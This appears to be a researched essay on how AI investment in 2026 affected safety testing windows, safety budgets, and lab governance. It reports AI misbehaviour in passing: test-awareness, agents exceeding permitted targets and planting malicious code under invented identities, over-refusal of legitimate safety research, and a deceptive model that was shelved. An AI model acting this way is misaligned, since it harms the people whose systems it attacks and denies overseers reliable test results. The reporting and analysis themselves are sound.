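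Automated tests often use one AI model to judge another, so the judge may be biased. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes an experiment in which models graded the same records of an AI agent's behaviour under different labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the records measurably more leniently when they were labelled as Claude's. For Opus 4.5, which Anthropic used for its main audit, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This small difference is reassuring about favouritism, but the audit can still miss problems that its tests never provoke.

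Models' ability to recognise tests is a more serious limit. In one set of evaluations, AISI found that every model could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked. If a model recognises a test, running it a thousand times may reveal little more than running it ten times.

Labs also use more testers than the length of their testing windows would lead one to expect. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other outsiders spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. Fifty people can put in 2,000 hours in a week, so this work could have fit in a short window, but it is still far more effort than ten hours of manual testing.

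System cards have also grown longer, which helps outsiders only if they can check the contents. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the card for those two models is 319 pages long.

### The Hugging Face breach and testing during training

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models did the damage while the company was testing them for safety, so a longer wait before release would not have prevented it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable model with bad goals "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". He and some other evaluators want outsiders to start testing during training.

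OpenAI's response partly followed this reasoning. It tightened its controls on training and testing, and required GPT-6 Astra to pass new alignment tests before staff could use it. It then restricted internal use for an initial period and paused work that did not meet the new rules. Internal tests can also stop a release, as when OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in them.

OpenAI also built a test based on the break-in, which checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards and Astra in none. But according to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found that Astra still sometimes went out of bounds, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests were different, but they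 show why a model needs outside testing even if it gets a perfect score on its developer's own test. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the system card warning that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

Earlier testing has its own risks. Testers who rush the setup of hacking tests could cause the accidents they are trying to prevent. When AISI ran such tests in July, it deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off Anthropic's safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge, who refused to accept it. Investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests while it tightened security.

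Outside scrutiny can also continue after a release, without lengthening the testing window before launch. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in the spring and warned that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. AISI had noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 refused some legitimate requests for help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem and reduced such refusals from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6.

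How much the final testing window matters therefore depends on the danger. A model that might escape control needs testing before anyone gives it powerful tools, and METR thinks outsiders can't check for this properly without deep access to a lab's internal systems. The public can misuse a model only after its release, so testing before release remains the last chance to find a hole like the one in GPT-5.5 before people can exploit it. A window of a few days does the most harm to testing for this kind of misuse.

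### Whether investment shortened the windows

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that commercial incentives and competition shorten the time for adversarial testing. They offer no measurements of testing time, and other causes could also shorten it.

One possible explanation for testers' complaints about lack of time is that models have become more capable. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and two models have since beaten that trend, The Decoder reported. At the newer rate, the tasks become nearly six times as long in a year. Tests have to get longer too, so testers would feel short of time even if labs gave them as many days as before. This explains the complaints better than it explains the case of Opus 4.6, which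 AISI had less time to test than earlier models.

Computing costs are also part of the reason, especially for the caps on testers' use. These costs are hard to separate from the boom because testers compete with paying customers for the same scarce machines.

Revenue growth could put pressure on labs to shorten testing, because each week of delay means losing more money. Suppose a new model will raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, and the company extends its testing from one week to four. In 2023, when its revenue was $41 million, the three extra weeks would have cost it about $240,000. At October 2026's pace of $81 billion a year, they would cost about $470 million. The company can afford to wait in both cases, but its managers have to justify a much larger loss in the second. They could avoid some of that loss by giving outsiders an unfinished version earlier, but the model might change before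 release, and the results might no longer apply.

Here the pressure comes from sales, and investment adds to it indirectly by paying for growth and encouraging labs to sign contracts that require more growth. This explanation fits the long-term fall in testing time from the six months allowed for GPT-4, but it fits the shorter-term changes badly. Anthropic gave AISI three days with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By June the company's valuation had more than doubled, yet outsiders spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those models were more dangerous, which probably mattered more than the valuation. With only sixteen entries in the table, several from the same tester, nobody can separate these causes using the kind of statistical analysis that economists have tried on drug review deadlines.

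Because access was voluntary, testers could do little when testing time shrank. Apollo could decline to give a verdict on Opus 4.6, but it had no power to delay the launch. Voluntary access doesn't by itself explain why testing time shrank, since access was also voluntary when OpenAI gave GPT-4's testers six months.

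## Whether spending on safety has kept up with investment

An investment boom is most likely to help safety practice through labs' safety budgets, because money buys chips and researchers more easily than it buys time for testing. It is hard to judge whether a boom has helped in this way, because a lab can spend more on safety every year while safety's share of its budget shrinks.

### Share and amount

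A hypothetical lab spends $1 billion a year on research, and its safety share, the part of research money or computing power that goes to safety work, is 20%. After a boom, it spends $10 billion a year and its safety share is 6%. Its safety spending has risen from $200 million to $600 million, while its spending on capability research, which makes models more powerful, has grown almost twelvefold, from $800 million to $9.4 billion. The lab could truthfully announce that it had tripled safety funding, even though critics would be right that its safety share had fallen by 70%.

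The amount spent on safety is what matters for jobs that cost about the same whatever else the lab is doing, such as protecting one data centre from thieves. For work that grows with the models, the share spent on safety is the better guide, because each new ability needs its own tests and a lab that runs ten times as many AI agents has ten times as much behaviour to monitor.

| If the need for safety work grows | Need after the boom | Safety money after the boom | Money relative to need, compared with before |
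|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1× | 3× | 300% |
| With the square root of capability spending | 3.4× | 3× | 88% |
| In proportion to capability spending | 11.75× | 3× | 26% |

The hypothetical lab is better off only if its need for safety work grows more slowly than roughly the square root of its capability spending. Nobody has measured how fast that need grows at real labs.

Economists have made different assumptions about what determines progress in safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab whose computing power doubles every six months. If safety research keeps a constant 5% share, it has twice as much computing power after six months. But in the model, what the lab learns about safety depends on the share, so the extra computing power alone doesn't speed up learning. This assumption seems too pessimistic for experiments that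 only need more machines, but it is more plausible for work that has to start again with each new AI model.

Older growth models by Chad Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner suggest that the share of resources spent on safety should rise with wealth. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption can quickly become worth less to them, while staying alive remains as valuable as ever, so they put more of their resources into safety. The invented lab instead put a smaller share into safety as it got richer. But those models describe whole societies, and a lab that hopes to lead a trillion-dollar market may value its next dollar as much as its last.

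### Anthropic's figures for one week

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that 6% of the computing power it used for research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety. For research carried out by AI agents, the share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) listed the kinds of work that counted as safety, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

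Anthropic calls both figures conservative. When computing power advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, Soni reported for Reuters. Many projects have both effects, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it more useful to customers. If another 10% of research computing served both aims equally, counting it as safety work could have raised the figure to 16% without any change in the research itself.

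The 6% is also a share of research computing only. Research, training and internal use made up about two thirds of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, so safety research would have used about 4% of the total, not counting misuse filters.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of effort because safety research usually needs less of it than training a large model does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that some safety research relies more on human expertise. A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts of a model's odd behaviour uses very little computing power, as does work on security and governance.

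One week can't show a trend, and it may not be typical. Labs train large models in bursts, and a big training run would lower that week's safety share even if every safety researcher worked as usual. Conversely, Anthropic's safety share probably rose when it postponed its next pretraining run in November, unless the machines were used for other capability research. It would have risen even if no staff had moved to safety projects.

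Anthropic's research computing cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical and the two figures cover the same work, roughly $360 million of that went to safety. According to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), the company's whole computing bill was nearly four times that of a year earlier. If research also took two thirds of the bill then, it cost about $1.5 billion, and Anthropic would have had to spend about 24% of that on safety to match the 2026 amount. The amount spent on safety has therefore very probably grown, but its share of research computing could have risen or fallen.

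Anthropic says it will publish such figures regularly, which would eventually show a trend. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company also plans to place third-party evaluators from several organisations inside its offices to monitor these and other numbers. It expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down together.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

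OpenAI had promised far more three years earlier. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It said that over the following four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had obtained so far to this work.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year later. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said that it never received close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly computing budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish one notable experiment, in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power limited its work on more ambitious ideas.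 Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams.

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarised a later New Yorker investigation, which put the team's actual share at 1–2%. That sounds like a plain breach of the promise, but the wording was loose enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and nearly all of it in the fourth year.

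The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As the company bought more, a fixed quantity of chips became a smaller and smaller share. Suppose that OpenAI's total doubled every year. The three readings would then have given safety these shares of the total:

| Reading of the promise | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
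| 20% of the 2023 total every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 total every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 1% of the 2023 total for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% |

Even on the most generous reading of its promise, OpenAI could have kept it and still ended with a safety share of 2.5%. During a boom, this kind of promise amounts to a smaller share of the company's resources every year, because it covers only part of what the company owned before the new money arrived.

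OpenAI disputes that it broke the promise. It told US senators in 2024 that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still upholding it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since it said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI made the promise when it announced the team, and refusing chips to the people hired for the work casts some doubt on its defence. The four years covered by the promise end in July 2027.

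OpenAI had already raised billions of dollars, so lack of money doesn't explain the refusals. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and Altman returned within days, though one said it had existed from the start. With Sutskever sidelined, the team had no one with enough influence to win arguments over chips, so it could lose resources even during a boom.

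Outsiders learned of this only from people who spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their shares. Departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause, that he was embarrassed by it, and that he would change it. Such clauses become a stronger deterrent as a company's valuation rises, because the shares staff could lose are worth more.

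### Why shares are hard to compare between labs

Benchmarks for how much should go to safety measure different things. OpenAI's 20% applied to its stock of computing power at one date. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a broader category than Anthropic's. Anthropic's 6% is well below both, but an unknown part of the gap is due to how Anthropic counts safety spending.

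The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies in six areas, from risk assessment to what they tell the public, and surveys them about their safety teams. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also among the top companies. The grades don't show what share of spending goes to safety at these companies, or at Meta or xAI, because a company can earn credit for good policies that cost it very little.

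*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a common system in which each company would log every job its chips run, with the owner, the data and the type of chip. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capability research. An outside auditor would check the result.

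Their rule for sorting research is stricter than Anthropic's. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. They want to verify a slowdown, which a company could avoid entirely if it could relabel its training experiments as safety research. However, a lab that reports its figures this way gets no credit for safety work that also improves the product. With further safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean six percentage points of a lab's computing power, the error could be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share. Auditors would detect a lab that secretly devoted half its machines to capability research, but not a cut in safety research from 6% to 4%.

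Raising safety's share of computing power also means taking chips from something else. In Gan's model, the lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, and it can take more for safety from either of the other two. Taking it from research delays better models and the day when the lab finishes its research and can turn those chips over to customers. If customers could use the freed chips immediately, they lose less by giving up some service now. Otherwise, some of the computing power should come from research too.

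Gan also finds that the lab should do the extra safety work early, because early knowledge reduces every later danger. In the main scenario, customers give up the equivalent of about two months' service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Those percentages depend on assumed levels of risk and are not a forecast. In the model, the extra chips for safety work come from those that serve customers. That shift is harder for a lab that has signed many long computing contracts, because revenue from customers pays for them, and a boom tends to hide this difficulty.

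### Grants that fell with share prices

Many safety researchers work outside the labs, at universities and nonprofits that rely on donations. Their biggest donors often made their fortunes in technology and still hold them in shares, so grants can shrink when share prices fall, even if the research is as useful as ever. This happened quickly in the autumn of 2022.

FTX, an early backer of Anthropic, also had a charitable arm called the FTX Future Fund. The fund opened in February 2022 to support AI safety, protection against pandemics and other work on humanity's long-term future, and by the end of June it had committed about $132 million. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

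Grants that nonprofits had already received were also at risk. US bankruptcy law lets creditors recover gifts that an insolvent company made before it failed, because the company received nothing of value in return. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later pursued the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, for information about $6.5 million it had received. Anthropic, a frontier lab, kept its FTX funding because it had sold shares in exchange for the money.

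The other large funder was in difficulty too. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, fell by 64% in 2022. That year Open Philanthropy cut its planned grants to charities recommended by GiveWell, which works mostly on global health, from $500 million to $350 million. After FTX failed, it paused most new commitments in the programmes that included AI safety while it decided how much more selective to be. It resumed in January 2023 with stricter standards, because its own assets had shrunk and projects that had counted on FTX were now asking it for money.

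If a foundation's shares fall that far, it must either cut its grants or spend a larger fraction of its assets. Suppose it owns $10 billion of one company's shares and gives away 5% a year, or $500 million. If the shares lose 64%, it has $3.6 billion left. It can keep giving 5% and cut its grants to $180 million, or keep its grants at $500 million and spend 14% of what remains. If it sells shares to maintain its grants and the price then recovers, as Meta's did in 2023, it will have sold them at a low price and missed the recovery on them.

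The pause lasted about two months, so it probably did less long-term harm than the FTX collapse. But together they left independent researchers short of money just before the labs attracted more of it than ever.

### Charitable money tied to AI shares

Since then, AI shares have become a much larger potential source of donations. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts each founder's wealth at about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

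Anthropic itself has also pledged 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported in October 2026. It also matches shares that staff promise to charity, and about half of the staff take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Altogether, about 20% of Anthropic's shares are meant for public purposes. The founders' pledge accounts for about eight percentage points and the fund for five, which leaves about seven for the staff's pledges and the company's matching shares.

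At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 20% of Anthropic is worth $300 billion. If the donors gave away 5% of that each year and a tenth of their donations went to AI safety, safety work would receive $1.5 billion a year. That is about twice what Anthropic seems to spend on computing power for safety research, based on the July week.

The Paypers reported that investors' estimates of Anthropic's worth fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to as little as $1.1 trillion in November. On those figures, the pledged shares lost $180 billion in value before anyone could sell them on the stock market.

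The Public Benefit Fund will make the upward swings larger. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board can add another 2% of the shares to the fund. If the value rose by half and the board added those shares, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so the fund would be worth 2.1 times as much. Charities would therefore gain the most when labs can most easily pay for safety work themselves.

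None of this money has to go to AI safety. The founders can choose their own causes, and Anthropic says the fund might, for example, make large donations to nonprofits, pay groups of people directly, or work on the effects of AI on jobs. Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political donations, so the fund can't pay for campaigns for stricter safety laws.

The money may also be slow to arrive. Wealthy Americans often give shares to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives them an immediate tax deduction. Longterm Wiki points out that these funds have no minimum payout, so a founder could put in billions and make few grants for years. A donor who expects AI to become more dangerous may reasonably want to keep money for later. But if Gan is right that early safety work is worth more, the money will achieve less if donors wait.

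The charitable stake in OpenAI is similar in size. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of the company, which AI Coachella Valley (2026) valued at roughly $220 billion when the company was worth $852 billion. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the same stake would be worth about $325 billion. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the foundation would begin with $25 billion for health research and making society more resilient to AI. But almost all of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, which has postponed its stock-market listing, and shares in a private company are much harder to turn into grants.

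### Evaluators whose funders own AI shares

These donations could make independent researchers less dependent on a lab's goodwill, but would tie their funding more closely to its share price. Mills described a lack of trust in independent evaluators, because some have close ties to the industry and investors and donors in AI research come from the same small pool.

CRUX, an evaluation project run by a group at Princeton University, shows how small the pool of funders is. It tests AI agents on long, untidy tasks that ordinary benchmarks leave out. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Dustin Moskovitz, whose money supports Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive behind Schmidt Sciences, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

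The results so far give no sign that this has made the project lenient toward AI companies. In its second study, agents worked on two unpublished research questions, and the scientists who had studied those questions rejected both results. Some of the project's tests are also cheap enough to run without rich donors. In the first study, an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Tests of whether a model can break into well-defended computers cost far more, and an evaluator needs a wealthy backer to run them.

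An evaluator funded by a donor who holds shares in a lab has only a weak direct financial incentive to go easy on that lab. If a damning report cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 1%, and a fifth of the shares were pledged to charity, the pledged shares would lose $3 billion. The evaluator's own grant might be $2 million, and the loss would hardly affect it. The donor has much more at stake, but if they have already promised the shares to charity, the loss falls mainly on the causes they would have supported. The greater danger is that an evaluator softens its findings in the hope of another grant or a job at the lab.

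Jobs at AI companies may matter more than grants. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) lists outside experts who had recently joined these companies. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left academia for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, went to OpenAI. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. The companies also offer access to models and decisions that outsiders can't see. Hashim compared the pattern to the revolving door between regulators and industry.

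Such moves can improve a lab's own safety work, because experts inside the lab have better information and may change its decisions. They also make independent research more expensive. If salaries at the labs triple, a nonprofit whose grants have doubled may afford fewer staff than before.

Public money would make funding for safety research less dependent on share prices. AISI's budget depends on British ministers and taxpayers, so AI investors cannot withdraw it. Jones has raised the possibility of a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. A 1% tax on Nvidia's sales of $81.6 billion in one quarter of early 2026 would have brought in about $816 million. The revenue would still rise and fall with chip sales, so a government that wanted steady research funding would have to save some of it in good years.

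## What investors and company boards do when safety and speed conflict

A few executives and directors decide how long a lab tests its models and how much it spends on safety. Investors seldom take part in those decisions, but they can put pressure on the lab by withholding money, selling their shares or hiring away its staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to reinstate him within five days after investors objected.

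### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had almost no formal power. A nonprofit controlled the business that built the models, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors had no vote. OpenAI capped their profits and advised them in its operating agreement to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had promised about $13 billion but had no board seat.

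On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. The timing was bad for the staff, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, about three times the company's value early in the year. An employee who expected $3 million from the sale might have got only $1 million at the old price, or the sale might not have happened at all.

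Thrive and other investors pressed OpenAI's board to bring Altman back, and Reuters reported that some were considering a lawsuit. Their case was weak because the directors owed them few legal duties. Microsoft had a better option than suing and offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed their letter.

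Investors could have waited for an explanation or worked with the new chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Two months before the board appointed him, Shear had written that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, it should drop to 1 or 2. He held the job for about two days before Altman returned. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board, and the share sale went ahead at the same valuation.

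The OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman, which investors pushed to reverse, was only partly about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, blamed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. But some of the mistrust was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, in one case, Altman told directors an internal safety panel had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved only one. Directors who can't trust such answers can't reliably judge whether a model is ready.

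The staff had reasons besides money to side with Altman, including anger that the board would not explain itself. No one can say how many would have signed if no share sale had been pending. The directors had the legal right to replace the chief executive, but they could not make anyone stay, and a rich partner was ready to employ the whole company.

### Money that depended on a new structure

OpenAI's later investors wrote a demand for restructuring into the terms of their funding. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, with the right to reclaim their money if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese technology group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Directors who wanted to keep the old structure would have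 had to raise the other $20 billion elsewhere.

The investors got most of what they wanted. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This change removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The directors must consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

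SoftBank accepted these terms and paid in full. This suggests that investors cared more about the cap on their profits than about a committee that might delay a model's release. They may also have doubted that the committee would do so, since nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

As far as the public knows, neither group of investors set conditions about testing. Investors who can make $20 billion depend on a company's legal form could also make it depend on four weeks of outside testing before each release. The safety protections in the final deal came from two state officials who had no money in the company.

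### Safety frameworks that changed

OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, about two weeks after announcing the SoftBank round. It reserved the right to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had shifted, announce the change publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

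OpenAI can most easily meet the condition about overall risk when a rival has already raised that risk. If five labs each release a poorly protected model that raises the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, though together they add about five points. The public announcement requirement is more useful because it would at least let outsiders know when OpenAI uses the clause.

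Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ranks models by AI Safety Level (ASL) and requires stronger protections at each higher level. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It reached ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not kept the promise. A spokesperson replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the current policy set thresholds for ASL-4. But the current policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had promised to specify in advance.

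Specifying tests in advance matters because a lab that sets the pass mark after seeing a model's results will be tempted to set one the model passes. On the other hand, Anthropic kept to the more expensive part of its policy when it applied the stricter ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 without being certain that the model needed them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not keep its safeguards ahead of their dangers. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to make such a commitment alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk. Under it, Anthropic would consider a delay mainly when it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, so it has a reason to keep going if it thinks it is second.

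Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion that month. There is no public sign that they asked for the change, which Kaplan attributed to competition. But they did not make their money conditional on Anthropic keeping its unusual promise, whereas SoftBank had made its investment in OpenAI conditional on the company's restructuring. In 2024, a safety researcher at a leading lab told Obsolete's reporter that voluntary rules would work only until companies got close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure would take over.

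### Amodei's essay and the fall in AI shares

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

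He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argued that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. By "pacing" he meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and protect them, and would let outsiders confirm that they had done so.

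The same weekend, Altman backed the call for a slowdown and told Fortune that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), the company moved its listing to 2027.

Anthropic and OpenAI were not listed, so when markets opened on Monday, investors sold shares in the companies' suppliers and backers instead. The closing prices come from 정 (2026), *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*, and Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*.

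| Share or index | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.72% |
| Marvell | −7.32% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% |
| Intel | −5.59% |
| Broadcom | −4.77% |
| AMD | −4.40% |
| Nvidia | −3.36% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.56% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |

Some accounts of the day, including *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026), mention a fall of up to 13%. That figure describes only SoftBank's shares at their lowest point, when they had dropped from ¥6,540 to ¥5,678, or 13.2%. They closed at ¥5,839. The 14% in Mint's headline does not match the prices in its article. AI shares as a group fell much less, and the wider market hardly moved.

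Investors had other bad news besides the essay. Saudi Arabia had shut an important oil pipeline, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Higher rates usually hurt most technology shares, but *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) found that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning while chipmakers fell. A fear of lower spending on chips explains that split, whereas a general fear of higher rates doesn't.

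Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies would "all stop building data centers" and collect the returns on those they had. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with more cash. On this reasoning, slowing down for safety would reduce chipmakers' sales but might leave the cloud companies with more money. Investors in chipmakers would then want a lab's board to oppose a slowdown, while investors in cloud companies would want it to support one.

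Some analysts doubted labs would slow down at all, and others thought a slowdown would do little harm. Luria noted that no lab had announced a halt to training. According to Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), analysts expected existing models to keep serving customers during a pause, and Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought growth would slow only a little. In Business Standard's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026), Max Kettner of the bank HSBC called the fears overblown and said building more slowly could eventually make AI companies more profitable. Dan Baker of the research firm Morningstar was more worried about governments, and said in Daily Excelsior's *Asian shares are mixed, OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* that SoftBank's fall probably reflected the chance of regulators slowing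 AI down.

SoftBank's lenders were calmer than its shareholders. The day after its shares fell, Stanciuc reported that the company had secured an $11.87 billion loan for its OpenAI investment, more than the $10 billion it had sought. The banks had probably settled most of the terms before Amodei published his essay, so the loan shows at most that they did not withdraw afterwards.

### What the labs did next

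On 22 September, ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* linked the timing to pressure on both companies to earn a return on massive investments while competing with cheap Chinese models.

Opus 5.5 is less of a contradiction than it looks, because it made existing abilities cheaper more than it added new ones. It matched Anthropic's flagship, Fable, on most tasks at a 20% lower price. Anthropic also gave it Fable's safeguards, which send risky requests to an older, weaker model. It was the best-behaved model the company had tested, but it often suspected that it was being tested, so Anthropic could not be sure it would behave as well in real use.

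The release also helped the share sale. Anthropic's growth had slowed over the summer, and by late October thezvi judged that Opus 5.5 had given it clearly the best product on the market again. If Anthropic had held the model back to study it for two more months, it would have had to present the slowdown to investors without a new model to counter it. Investors did not need to ask for speed, because Anthropic's managers could see that a delay would lower the share price.

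OpenAI made the opposite choice six days later, when it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reported. The company had planned to release the model in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

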